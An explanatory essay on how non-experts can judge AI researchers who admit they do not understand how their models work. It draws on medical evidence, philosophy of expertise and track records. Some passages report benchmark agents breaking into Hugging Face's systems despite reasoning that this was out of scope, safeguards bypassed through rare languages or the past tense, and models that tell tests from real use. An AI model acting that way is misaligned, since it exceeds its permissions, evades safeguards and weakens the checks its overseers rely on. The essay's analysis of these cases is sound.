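# How non-experts should weigh AI experts' statements when the experts say the mechanisms are not understood

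## What do AI experts say they do not understand?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents that now write code and carry out research, run on neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that gets its abilities from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A few companies build the most capable networks. Their researchers publish test results, describe what they find inside the networks and warn about what later ones may do. They also say that they do not know how the networks produce their behaviour.

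Legislators, journalists and chemists are usually non-experts in AI, meaning they cannot check the field's claims by working in it or following it closely. They have to choose whether to defer to AI researchers, which means forming an opinion or making a decision based on what someone else believes. Doctors and physicists are the familiar examples of experts worth deferring to, and people trust them largely because they understand hearts and particles. AI researchers fit this model poorly because they say they do not understand the mechanisms of the systems they study.

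### How training makes something its makers cannot read

A neural network is made of neurons, which are loosely modeled on brain cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from the neurons before it, multiplies each one by a weight (a number for the strength of that connection), adds the results and passes on a simple function of the total. Neurons sit in layers, and a large language model has billions of weights or more. Text enters the first layer as numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word.

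At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then repeat one step an enormous number of times. They feed in a stretch of text, compare the network's prediction with the word that really came next, and compute a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the prediction was. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight slightly that way:

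$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$

$w$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the text is "the capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. After the step, that probability might be 0.21. No programmer wrote down what a capital is or chose which weights should store the fact.

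*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over a hundred experts helped to shape, describes how developers train AI models. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or answers in mathematics and code that a program can verify. They typically alternate between adjusting and testing until the model meets their specification. Developers use test results to decide when to stop, so the process never requires anyone to know how the model passes.

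Developers can print out every weight in a model and replay every multiplication, but they do not know the mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour. A list of billions of numbers does not show which of them do what. Searching for the neuron that stands for Paris mostly fails, because one neuron usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts and one concept spreads over many neurons. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which rarely mean anything until they combine, and nobody has a dictionary of the combinations.

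### What the builders have admitted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that people outside the field are right to worry about this. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He compared developing a model to growing a plant. Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species and arranges the water, light and trellis, but neither decides the exact shape that grows. Amodei also called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is debatable, because doctors have long used treatments that work for unknown reasons.

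OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a competitor of Anthropic, makes much the same admission in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". He compared studying AI to neuroscience, where researchers find some small mechanisms but cannot describe how the whole works in a way they fully understand. Bengio and colleagues, who write for governments, agree that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

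Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, also uses the image of growing in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Some of this agreement is shared vocabulary, since Amodei credits the phrase to his co-founder Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. The repetition is therefore weaker evidence than several independent statements would be.

Other statements from the same month sound similar to Amodei's but are not quite about mechanism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", as VandeHei and Allen report. They also quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". (An alignment audit checks whether a model has aims its developers did not intend.) Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Pachocki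 told reporters it will keep getting harder to monitor what models are thinking. Altman was referring to effects on the world, Hubinger to inspecting models, and Pachocki to monitoring them while they work.

### Three things that "we do not understand it" can mean

Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, such as bad medical advice to a patient, even though they can see what it wrote. Techniques for explaining outputs exist, but Bengio and colleagues warn that they require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. The lack of explanations already has legal consequences. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where opaque models cannot be used because the law requires an explanation for each decision.

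Predicting what the next model will do is a separate problem from explaining the current one. Pachocki writes that large training runs are experiments and that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". Part of the difficulty is that developers train models on a stand-in for what they want. For example, they optimise the prediction of the next word when the goal is a helpful and accurate product, and the two only partly coincide. Someone who could explain every output of today's best model would still not know what ten times the computing power would bring, because the larger model's weights do not exist yet and will have different values. Pachocki adds that it is also becoming harder to establish exactly how capable an existing model is.

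AI experts also say they do not understand how models will behave in conditions nobody has tested. A model can behave well in every trial and still behave badly in a setting the trials left out. Researchers have got past safeguards by writing a forbidden request in a language that was rare in the training data, or by putting it in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues describe a more worrying case, a study that gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, which would explain how behaviour that training instilled in some situations carries over to others. He says it probably won't get one soon without help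 from more powerful AI.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to one boundary, in that they did not try to manipulate people into letting them in, but they crossed others, against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings during training. With a good theory of generalization, OpenAI could have predicted which boundaries the agents would keep to. Fifteen months earlier, Amodei had written that no unexpected behaviour had yet risen to a major level of concern, a statement that is now out of date. After the break-in, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened security.

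Amodei attributes the inability to rule out bad behaviour to not knowing the mechanisms, and he is probably right about much of it. But an engineer can rule out bad behaviour in a device she cannot explain if it will only face a few conditions and she has tested it in all of them. Developers cannot do this for a general-purpose model, because users can type anything into it. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not show how they behave in use.

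### What they do know

AI researchers still know a lot about their subject. They know the architecture and the training algorithm exactly, because they wrote them. They know what data the model was trained on, what problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, though they keep much of this private. They have also measured a great deal of the model's behaviour. Outsiders have very little of this knowledge.

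They know some statistical regularities too, and one of these is impressive. Test loss is the average error of a model on data that it did not see in training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats it as the most important single measurement of such a system, and one might expect it to depend in some hopelessly tangled way on thousands of design choices. In fact it falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data or weights. The curve is a power law, which for computing power $C$ looks roughly like

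$L \approx a C^{-b}$

with $a$ and $b$ constants that researchers fit to past results. With invented numbers, if ten times the computing power takes the loss from 3.0 to 2.7, another factor of ten should take it to about 2.43. Nobody has a full explanation. The paper's comparison is with Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists found as regularities long before anyone could derive them, and it takes the neatness of the curve as a strong hint that a simple explanation is waiting. Perhaps so, though a neat curve is only a hint.

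The scaling laws are consistent with Pachocki's surprises because they predict loss, which is an average over a huge amount of text. We can't tell from a forecast that loss will drop by a tenth whether the new model will be able to break into a server.

### What they report all the same

From this mixture of knowledge and ignorance the experts issue statements of very different kinds. A capability report says that a system can or cannot do some task, usually because somebody tested it. Bengio and colleagues offered one in February 2026: AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. (Such figures date fast. By September Pachocki was describing models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems.)

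Interpretability findings describe what goes on inside a model. Outside investigators studying the Hugging Face break-in read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. VandeHei and Allen report that one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible, and that its "peers" were doing it anyway. OpenAI counts reading such text as a form of interpretability, but a loose one, since the text may not match the underlying computation. OpenAI's November 2025 work on a small, specially trained model is a stricter case. The researchers isolated the few connections the model uses to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. Those connections could still do this after the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed without them.

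Risk estimates are judgments of how likely some future harm is. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that a very capable agent trained for malicious ends is "likely" to go beyond what its operator intended, perhaps into more extreme malice. He gave no figure. Other experts give a numerical probability of catastrophe, and the number can make their estimate look more like a measurement than it is.

### Why a non-expert has to take somebody's word

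The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that trusting experts is usually more rational than rejecting what they say and investigating the matter oneself. He begins with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could gather, or at least imagine gathering, the evidence for any one of them, but he could not do it for all of them, and for some he lacks the talent. He struggled with first-year calculus, for example, and cannot read the work that supports relativity.

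Hardwig proposes that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word, but needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. He calls these an odd sort of reason because they do not bear on the claim itself. Learning that oncologists have studied smoking gives a layperson evidence that they have done the necessary inquiry, but it does not strengthen the case against smoking. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder, less tested and so less rational beliefs. Hardwig allows that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest, and may have to suspend judgement where experts disagree.

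In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi accepts that laypeople depend on experts but rejects the claim that they have no evidence. This view is easier to accept, since it seems strange to say that a doctor's considered opinion is no evidence about a patient's heart. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view a layperson's reasons are only as good as the expert's.

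Experts depend on testimony too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced. AI experts depend on testimony even more, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies have stronger systems in-house than the ones they release, so even a skilled outsider often cannot repeat the work. The investigators of the July break-in relied in part on the same kind of system they were investigating. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", in words quoted by VandeHei and Allen.

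Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If the claim is that a model passed a test, that person is whoever ran the test. If the claim is about why the model passed, there may be no such person. If the claim is that a future model will probably do harm, it is hard to say what would count as having the evidence. Hardwig requires an expert to have carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, but not to be right or to understand everything. AI researchers have certainly carried out such inquiry, but he adds that it makes an expert less likely to be mistaken only where it is an effective way of settling the question. Experts normally show that their inquiry is effective by coming to understand their subject. AI experts say they have not, so a non-expert would need some other reason to trust them.

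## What does knowing the mechanism add to knowing that something works?

A good test can show that something works even when nobody knows how. Doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody can explain because patients in trials did better with them than without them. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) mentions modafinil, which keeps people awake and whose package insert lists its mechanism as unknown. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Doctors have therefore had a long time to learn what they lose by not knowing how a treatment works.

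### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this practice against critics who want doctors to avoid AI programs that cannot give reasons for their diagnoses, even accurate ones. The critics' idea of an expert comes from fields such as structural engineering. An engineer who designs a bridge knows the loads, the materials and the equations that connect them, so she can explain each decision and calculate in advance what the bridge will bear. Doctors rarely know that much. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. London cites Aristotle, who noticed that a healer with experience and no theory often gets better results than someone with theory alone. For example, a healer who knows that chicken does patients good can help them more than a theorist who knows that lean meat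 does but doesn't know that chicken is lean.

London also argues that a careful trial is often a better guide than a theory. A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects nobody has thought of. If the treated patients do better, the treatment is the likely cause, and researchers need no theory of the disease to conclude this. Theories have a poor record. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. For a long time, surgeons preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false.

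The failure rate slightly understates the value of theory. Nobody knows how often chemicals picked at random would succeed, but presumably it would be far less than one time in ten. London's point still holds, because it is about which evidence should take priority when a doctor has to choose a treatment, not whether researchers should theorise.

### A mechanism that misled doctors

After a heart attack, some patients' hearts produce extra, badly timed beats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats caused the deaths, so drugs that suppressed the beats should save lives. They prescribed two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that did suppress the beats.

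The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. Its organisers enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour, and admitted them to the main comparison only if a drug had already suppressed those beats. The drugs had therefore done what the theory required in the patients being compared. The organisers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch's *final report cast study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times that on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on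 the drugs and 95% of those on placebo were alive at one year.

Some philosophers treat this case as a reason to ignore mechanisms. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, reply that doctors had assumed a mechanism without properly examining the evidence for it. In particular, they had little reason to think that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths. The old advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, so that they would not choke on vomit, also relied on a mechanism that had not been properly examined, and it led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

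The reply is fair, though it is easier to make in hindsight. It also doesn't help a non-expert much, because a well-supported explanation and one that merely sounds right can be equally fluent. A non-expert can ask which outcome the researchers measured. Before the trial, doctors had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats but hardly any that they prevented deaths. They relied on the theory to infer that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

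### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that mechanisms deserve a larger place in medicine than this history suggests. Their thesis is that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to establish both a correlation and a mechanism that accounts for it. The correlation must hold after researchers allow for confounders, which are other factors connected with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. If $A$ is the treatment, $B$ is recovery and $C$ stands for all the plausible confounders, then learning whether a patient had the treatment must still change the probability of recovery once $C$ is fixed:

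$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid C)$

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, stresses that the thesis requires establishing only that a mechanism exists, not the details of how it works. In his example, a large study found a correlation between the heaviest mobile phone use and certain cancers, and a second study confirmed it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found the evidence of a mechanism weak, judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not declare phones a cause.

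Evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach, ranks randomised trials near the top as evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at or near the bottom. Williamson's first argument, about the role of clinical studies, is that this ranking cannot account for some sensible judgements. One example is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Early studies without random assignment suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it did so. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the case for the machine was already strong enough without these trials.

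The ranking also fails in the opposite direction. In 2001 a researcher published a tongue-in-cheek randomised trial in which someone had prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The prayed-for group had had shorter stays. Almost nobody concludes that the prayer worked, and Williamson argues that this is because science leaves no room for a mechanism that acts backwards in time. Another explanation is that the idea was so improbable beforehand that a single trial could not make it credible. Williamson finds that explanation too subjective, but in both, background knowledge outweighs a well-designed trial.

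His other argument is that knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge when they can extrapolate a result to conditions they haven't studied. No study had measured people's exposure to benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and smoke, together with their cancers. The cancer agency still classed it as a cause of cancer in humans, because it caused cancer in animals and there was excellent evidence that the mechanism in humans was similar. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so the agency did not apply the finding to humans.

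### Smoking and the critics

Jeremy Howick, a critic of the thesis, points to treatments that doctors accepted on clinical studies alone, such as general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Williamson doubts that clinical studies were the only basis for accepting these treatments. He also says that studies can themselves show that a mechanism exists. If enough large, well-run trials agree, and researchers can rule out chance, bias and confounding, then some mechanism must connect the treatment to the outcome, even if no one knows what it is. He admits that evidence this good is rare.

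Smoking is a harder case for him. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, recounts how Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody had yet worked out how smoke causes tumours. The College had considered whether something else, such as a genetic disposition, led people both to smoke and to fall ill, and had found that this explanation fit the evidence less well. It then suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. Alex Broadbent, another critic, takes such cases to show that researchers can solidly confirm a cause well before they know the mechanism.

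Defenders of the thesis can reply that the link was not yet established in 1962, or that the studies had already shown that some mechanism existed. Wilde finds neither reply convincing, though he grants that the history allows more than one reading. Donald Gillies offers a weaker thesis, that the mechanism only has to be plausible given what scientists already know. Smoking easily meets this standard, because smoke contains many chemicals, some of them reach the lungs, and experiments had shown that certain chemicals cause cancer. Wilde objects that the weaker thesis fits badly with Russo and Williamson's view that causal claims in medicine explain things by pointing to mechanisms that really exist. He proposes separating what it takes to establish a causal claim from what follows once it is established. Doctors could start with a plausible mechanism and, having shown that smoking causes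 cancer, conclude that there must be a real one.

Gillies's version seems to fit the smoking case best, and its drawback for a theory of explanation does not matter to someone deciding whether to quit smoking. More important for AI, nobody in this dispute requires the details of a mechanism before believing a well-supported result. A neural network certainly has a mechanism, so the Russo-Williamson thesis gives no reason to doubt a sound test of an AI system. The thesis does make extrapolation harder to justify, because one needs to know whether the mechanism in the new case is similar to the old one.

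### From adults to children to ten times the dose

Suppose that 2,000 adults with migraine take part in a trial of a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Chance assigns 1,000 of them to 50 milligrams of the drug and 1,000 to a placebo. Two hours later, 600 of those on the drug are free of pain and 400 of those on the placebo. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much chance might have moved it, is

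$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000}} \approx 0.022$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 16 to 24 points. A doctor can tell an adult who resembles the trial participants that the drug frees about one extra patient in five from pain. Learning the mechanism would add almost nothing to that statement.

The statement has limits even for adults. Cartwright (2011) points out in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* that a trial shows that the treatment caused the outcome in some participants, but not which ones. A trial can also miss rare harms. If none of the 1,000 people on the drug had a stroke, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because a drug with that rate would produce no strokes in about 5% of trials this size ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$).

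If a parent asks about giving the drug to an eight-year-old, the doctor has to get from what Cartwright calls "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us". The trial included no children, and Parkkinen and colleagues list children among the groups in whom trials may be impossible for practical or ethical reasons. Knowing the mechanism would help, because researchers could then check whether children have the receptor the drug acts on and the enzyme that clears it from the blood.

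Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that knowing the mechanism is much more useful for rejecting an extrapolation than for justifying one. A single relevant difference, such as a missing enzyme, is enough to reject it. To justify it, researchers would have to compare nearly every step at which children and adults might differ, and something they had overlooked could still cancel the effect. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who choose their own meals may just eat more. Pérez-González and Iranzo also argue that evidence of mechanisms is not always necessary. The doctor could look for small studies in children, or check how often earlier migraine drugs worked in children after they had worked in adults. Those are reasonable grounds for a guess, but the doctor should tell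 patients that it is a guess.

Ten times the dose is worse still. The trial gives the benefit at two doses, 0 points at no dose and 20 points at 50 milligrams. A straight line through those points predicts a benefit of 200 points at 500 milligrams, which is impossible, so the line must bend somewhere. Two curves that fit the trial perfectly, with the dose $d$ in milligrams, are

$\frac{40d}{d + 50} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{22d}{d + 5}$

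Both give exactly 20 points at 50 milligrams, but at 500 milligrams one gives about 36 and the other about 22. Neither shows where poisoning begins, which might be at 100 milligrams or at 5,000. Researchers who knew the mechanism could say something about where the benefit levels off and which organ would fail first. Without that knowledge, they would have to test intermediate doses carefully and watch what happened.

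Anyone who extends the trial's result is relying on two beliefs: that the drug works under the trial's conditions ($W$), and that the new case is like the trial in every way that matters ($L$). If both are true, the drug works in the new case. A person's credence in that, meaning their degree of belief expressed as a probability, should therefore be at least

$P(W) \times P(L \mid W)$

Suppose our credence that a drug works in the trial's conditions is 0.99. Our credence that a new patient is relevantly like the adults in the trial might be 0.98 for a similar adult and 0.70 for a child. Multiplying gives 0.97 for the adult and 0.69 for the child, though our credence that the drug works for them can be higher, since it might work for some other reason. A new trial with ten times as many adults could raise the 0.99 to 0.999, but the child's figure would only rise from 0.693 to 0.699. More testing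 of the same kind hardly helps because the doubt is mostly about whether the child is like those adults.

Black-box evidence, which comes from observing inputs and outputs without knowing the mechanism, can fully support a claim about the conditions of the test. Knowing the mechanism helps most when a claim goes beyond those conditions, because it is often the best guide to which differences matter. Past success can also be a guide. AI developers extend scaling curves from smaller models to larger ones without a full explanation of why the curves hold, and they have grounds to do so because earlier extensions were accurate. A false theory can be worse than none, because it can make a doctor confident that two cases are alike when they aren't.

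Findings of harm need the same care. After the heart trial, many doctors concluded that flecainide was dangerous in people with almost any structural heart disease, including kinds the trial had not covered. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation but accepts the warning for patients like those in the trial. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 flecainide patients, whose rhythm problems began above the heart's main pumping chambers, with 154 patients at a research clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison was not randomized, so it is much weaker evidence than the trial, but it does cover patients of a kind the trial did not study.

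### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug sold in a pharmacy is the same molecule that was tested in the trial, but AI developers replace their models within months. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as leading coding tests when it came out in February 2025, and Anthropic had released Claude 4 by the middle of that year. The heart trial followed its patients for longer than the gap between those releases. A result for one model is direct evidence about that model only, so applying it to the successor is an extrapolation, rather like using a trial of one migraine drug to judge a chemically related drug.

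Trials also depend on patients being alike. In Cartwright's example, the Heimlich manoeuvre works on almost everyone who is choking because human bodies share the same basic structure. Chatbots are tested on requests, which have no such shared structure. However, AI testers have one large advantage over doctors, which is that they can run the same model a million times and change a single word between runs. This makes black-box evidence about AI easy to gather and potentially very precise, within the range of requests the testers thought to include.

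London advises approving an AI program only for the specific tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. He discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. The network could help to find patients who were at risk despite normal care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could do without intensive care would have killed people. London's rule would prevent that use. The rule suits a program that reads scans, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that the same person uses for questions about both taxes and chest pains.

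Another difference between drugs and AI models is that some models can distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Patients who know they are in a drug trial may respond differently, so researchers hide from them whether they are getting the drug or the placebo, but the drug itself cannot detect the trial. To the extent that a model can tell tests from real use, the two are different conditions even when the request is the same. Testers can try to make them indistinguishable, but they need to know which clues the model picks up, and that is partly a question about its mechanism.

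AI systems, unlike drugs, can also have opponents who try to make them fail. Zittrain describes how MIT students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, yet Google's image recognition program labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a plastic turtle that the program classified as a rifle from every angle. A random sample of photographs would not have contained either one. The program's high accuracy on ordinary pictures was real and well supported, but it gave no protection against someone looking for inputs it would get wrong. Zittrain also worries about systems that interact. Ten drugs of unknown mechanism can be combined in 1,013 ways and twenty in more than a million, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. AI systems raise the same problem because they increasingly use one another's output.

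Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, thinks people overstate the importance of not understanding how AI systems work. VentureBeat reports his warning against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internal workings. He says that most technologies do not meet that standard and that people should judge a system by whether it performs reliably under real conditions. Many safety measures, such as filters that check a model's answers before a user sees them, work without anyone examining the model's internal workings.

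Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, had earlier used the phrase for a somewhat different mistake, the excuse that nobody is to blame for what a system does because nobody can understand it. Kroll replies that the people who deploy a system have judged it fit for some purpose, and others can demand to see the grounds for that judgement. On this view, careful validation does far more good than explaining each output. The argument is strong for a credit-scoring program, which can be tested against its purpose, and weaker for a general-purpose model.

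Amodei puts more weight than Kapoor does on understanding the insides of models, because he thinks ignorance of them makes bad behaviour hard to rule out. Much of their disagreement arises because they are discussing different claims. Kapoor is right that a company can learn whether a coding assistant is reliable by watching it work for thousands of programmers, and dismissing that evidence because nobody can explain the model would be the fallacy he describes. Amodei is talking about behaviour that has not yet appeared, and it is not a fallacy to say that ignorance of the mechanism matters there. A model still in training cannot yet meet Kapoor's own standard, which is reliability under real conditions. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe from models nobody has built is even further from anything anyone has tested.

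## How can someone outside a field tell which expert to trust?

Suppose two AI researchers testify to a legislature about a new model. One thinks the company should release it, and the other thinks it is too dangerous. A legislator who has never worked with neural networks has to decide which of them to believe before the vote. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. Researchers can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but the legislator has no opinions about neural networks that she trusts enough to use as a standard.

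Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman thought novices could do somewhat better, because they can gather evidence about the experts even when they can't judge the subject. He listed five sources: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (usually formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". His examples also came from fields such as astronomy and rocketry, where experts understand a good deal about how things work.

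### Statements that become checkable

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, even though a novice who could tell which of an expert's past answers were right would hardly seem to need the expert. His solution is that she may later be able to check a statement that she couldn't check when it was made. In 2001, only people with astronomical training could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who cannot check it from their current position and exoteric for people who can, so the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another.

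A novice who sees an astronomer get many statements right can infer that the astronomer has some way of finding out the answers, even without knowing what it is. The inference is stronger when the question had many possible answers. A doctor who picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands was probably not guessing, while someone who correctly said that a share price would rise may well have guessed.

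Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, argues that an expert need not understand the subject either. His example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs. Grundmann thinks Ramanujan did not understand why his solutions were right, but that less gifted mathematicians should still have deferred to him because he was extremely reliable. This description of Ramanujan is harsh, but the principle seems sound, and it means that AI researchers can be experts even if they cannot explain their systems. But people can know that someone like Ramanujan is reliable only if they have another way to check his answers, so a record of being right matters more for experts who can't explain their answers.

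### Arguments and credentials without understanding

Goldman thinks a novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because she can't check most of its premises. She can also judge how well each expert handles objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression.

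Grundmann describes a German television debate between two professors in January 2019. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, disputed the evidence that small amounts of nitrogen oxides above the legal limit are harmful. He argued that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would be dead within months if the evidence were right. He was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side, while his opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and countless studies. The audience did not know what to think. But viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Köhler had never done research on nitrogen oxides and that the great majority of relevant scientists shared the epidemiologist's view.

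The epidemiologist at least had studies that addressed the question, but when two AI researchers argue about why a model behaves as it does, each may be offering an explanation that neither can check. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how well AI researchers judge methods without seeing the results. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had worked better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair and wrote down their reasons. The researchers had published an average of about 19 papers each.

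The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about as often as a coin toss would be. Complicated mathematics often misled the researchers when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. Individual researchers sided with their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. With only 45 pairs, the panels' true success rate on such pairs might be anywhere from a third to nearly two thirds, and even the upper end is low for people who could all give reasons for their answers.

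AI researchers' arguments can still be useful, because researchers know a lot about matters such as how a test was run or whether the training data already contained the answers. If one witness raises an objection about such a matter and the other has no reply, the legislator has learned something. She should give much less weight to a persuasive account of what the model is doing inside.

Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman points out that a degree is a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone can train a network and test it properly, but not that they know why networks behave as they do, because the examiners don't know either.

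Not knowing the mechanism matters less when judging experts' interests, since a researcher whose employer wants to sell a model has a reason to call it safe whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Agreement among experts becomes harder to weigh, because many of them may have adopted the same guess. Track records are affected least. If a researcher says in March that models will pass a certain test by December, anyone can check the result in December, whether or not the researcher had a theory. But this only helps when the outcome arrives in time to be useful. Today's legislator can't check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 any more than a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, and the forecaster lacks the astronomer's long record of similar predictions that came true.

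### How a good track record can mislead

A short track record can look good by luck. Someone who guesses at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five yes-or-no questions all right, so about three in a hundred such people will have a perfect record. Huang uses a computer model in *Track Records* to show that longer records may not solve this problem, even when they are complete and everyone can see them.

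The scientists in the model are all trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her credence in each answer. Some do this almost perfectly and others make large random errors. Each scientist also consults the colleagues with the best records so far. The choosiest consult only the top 5%, and the least choosy consult the whole top half. A scientist's new credence in an answer $H$ is

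$P_{\text{new}}(H) = c\,P_{\text{own}}(H) + (1 - c)\,P_{\text{others}}(H)$

Here $P_{\text{own}}$ is what she concludes from her own toss, $P_{\text{others}}$ is the average credence of the colleagues she consults, and $c$ is the weight she gives to her own evidence. The model assigns each scientist a value of $c$ at random between 0 and 1.

The records come from predictions of the next toss. A scientist who gives heads a probability of $q$ scores

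$1 - (q - x)^2$

where $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If she gives heads a probability of 0.3, she scores 0.51 when the coin lands heads and 0.91 when it lands tails. Her record is her average score so far. These assumptions are about as kind to track records as they could be, since nobody can hide a failure and nobody disputes a result.

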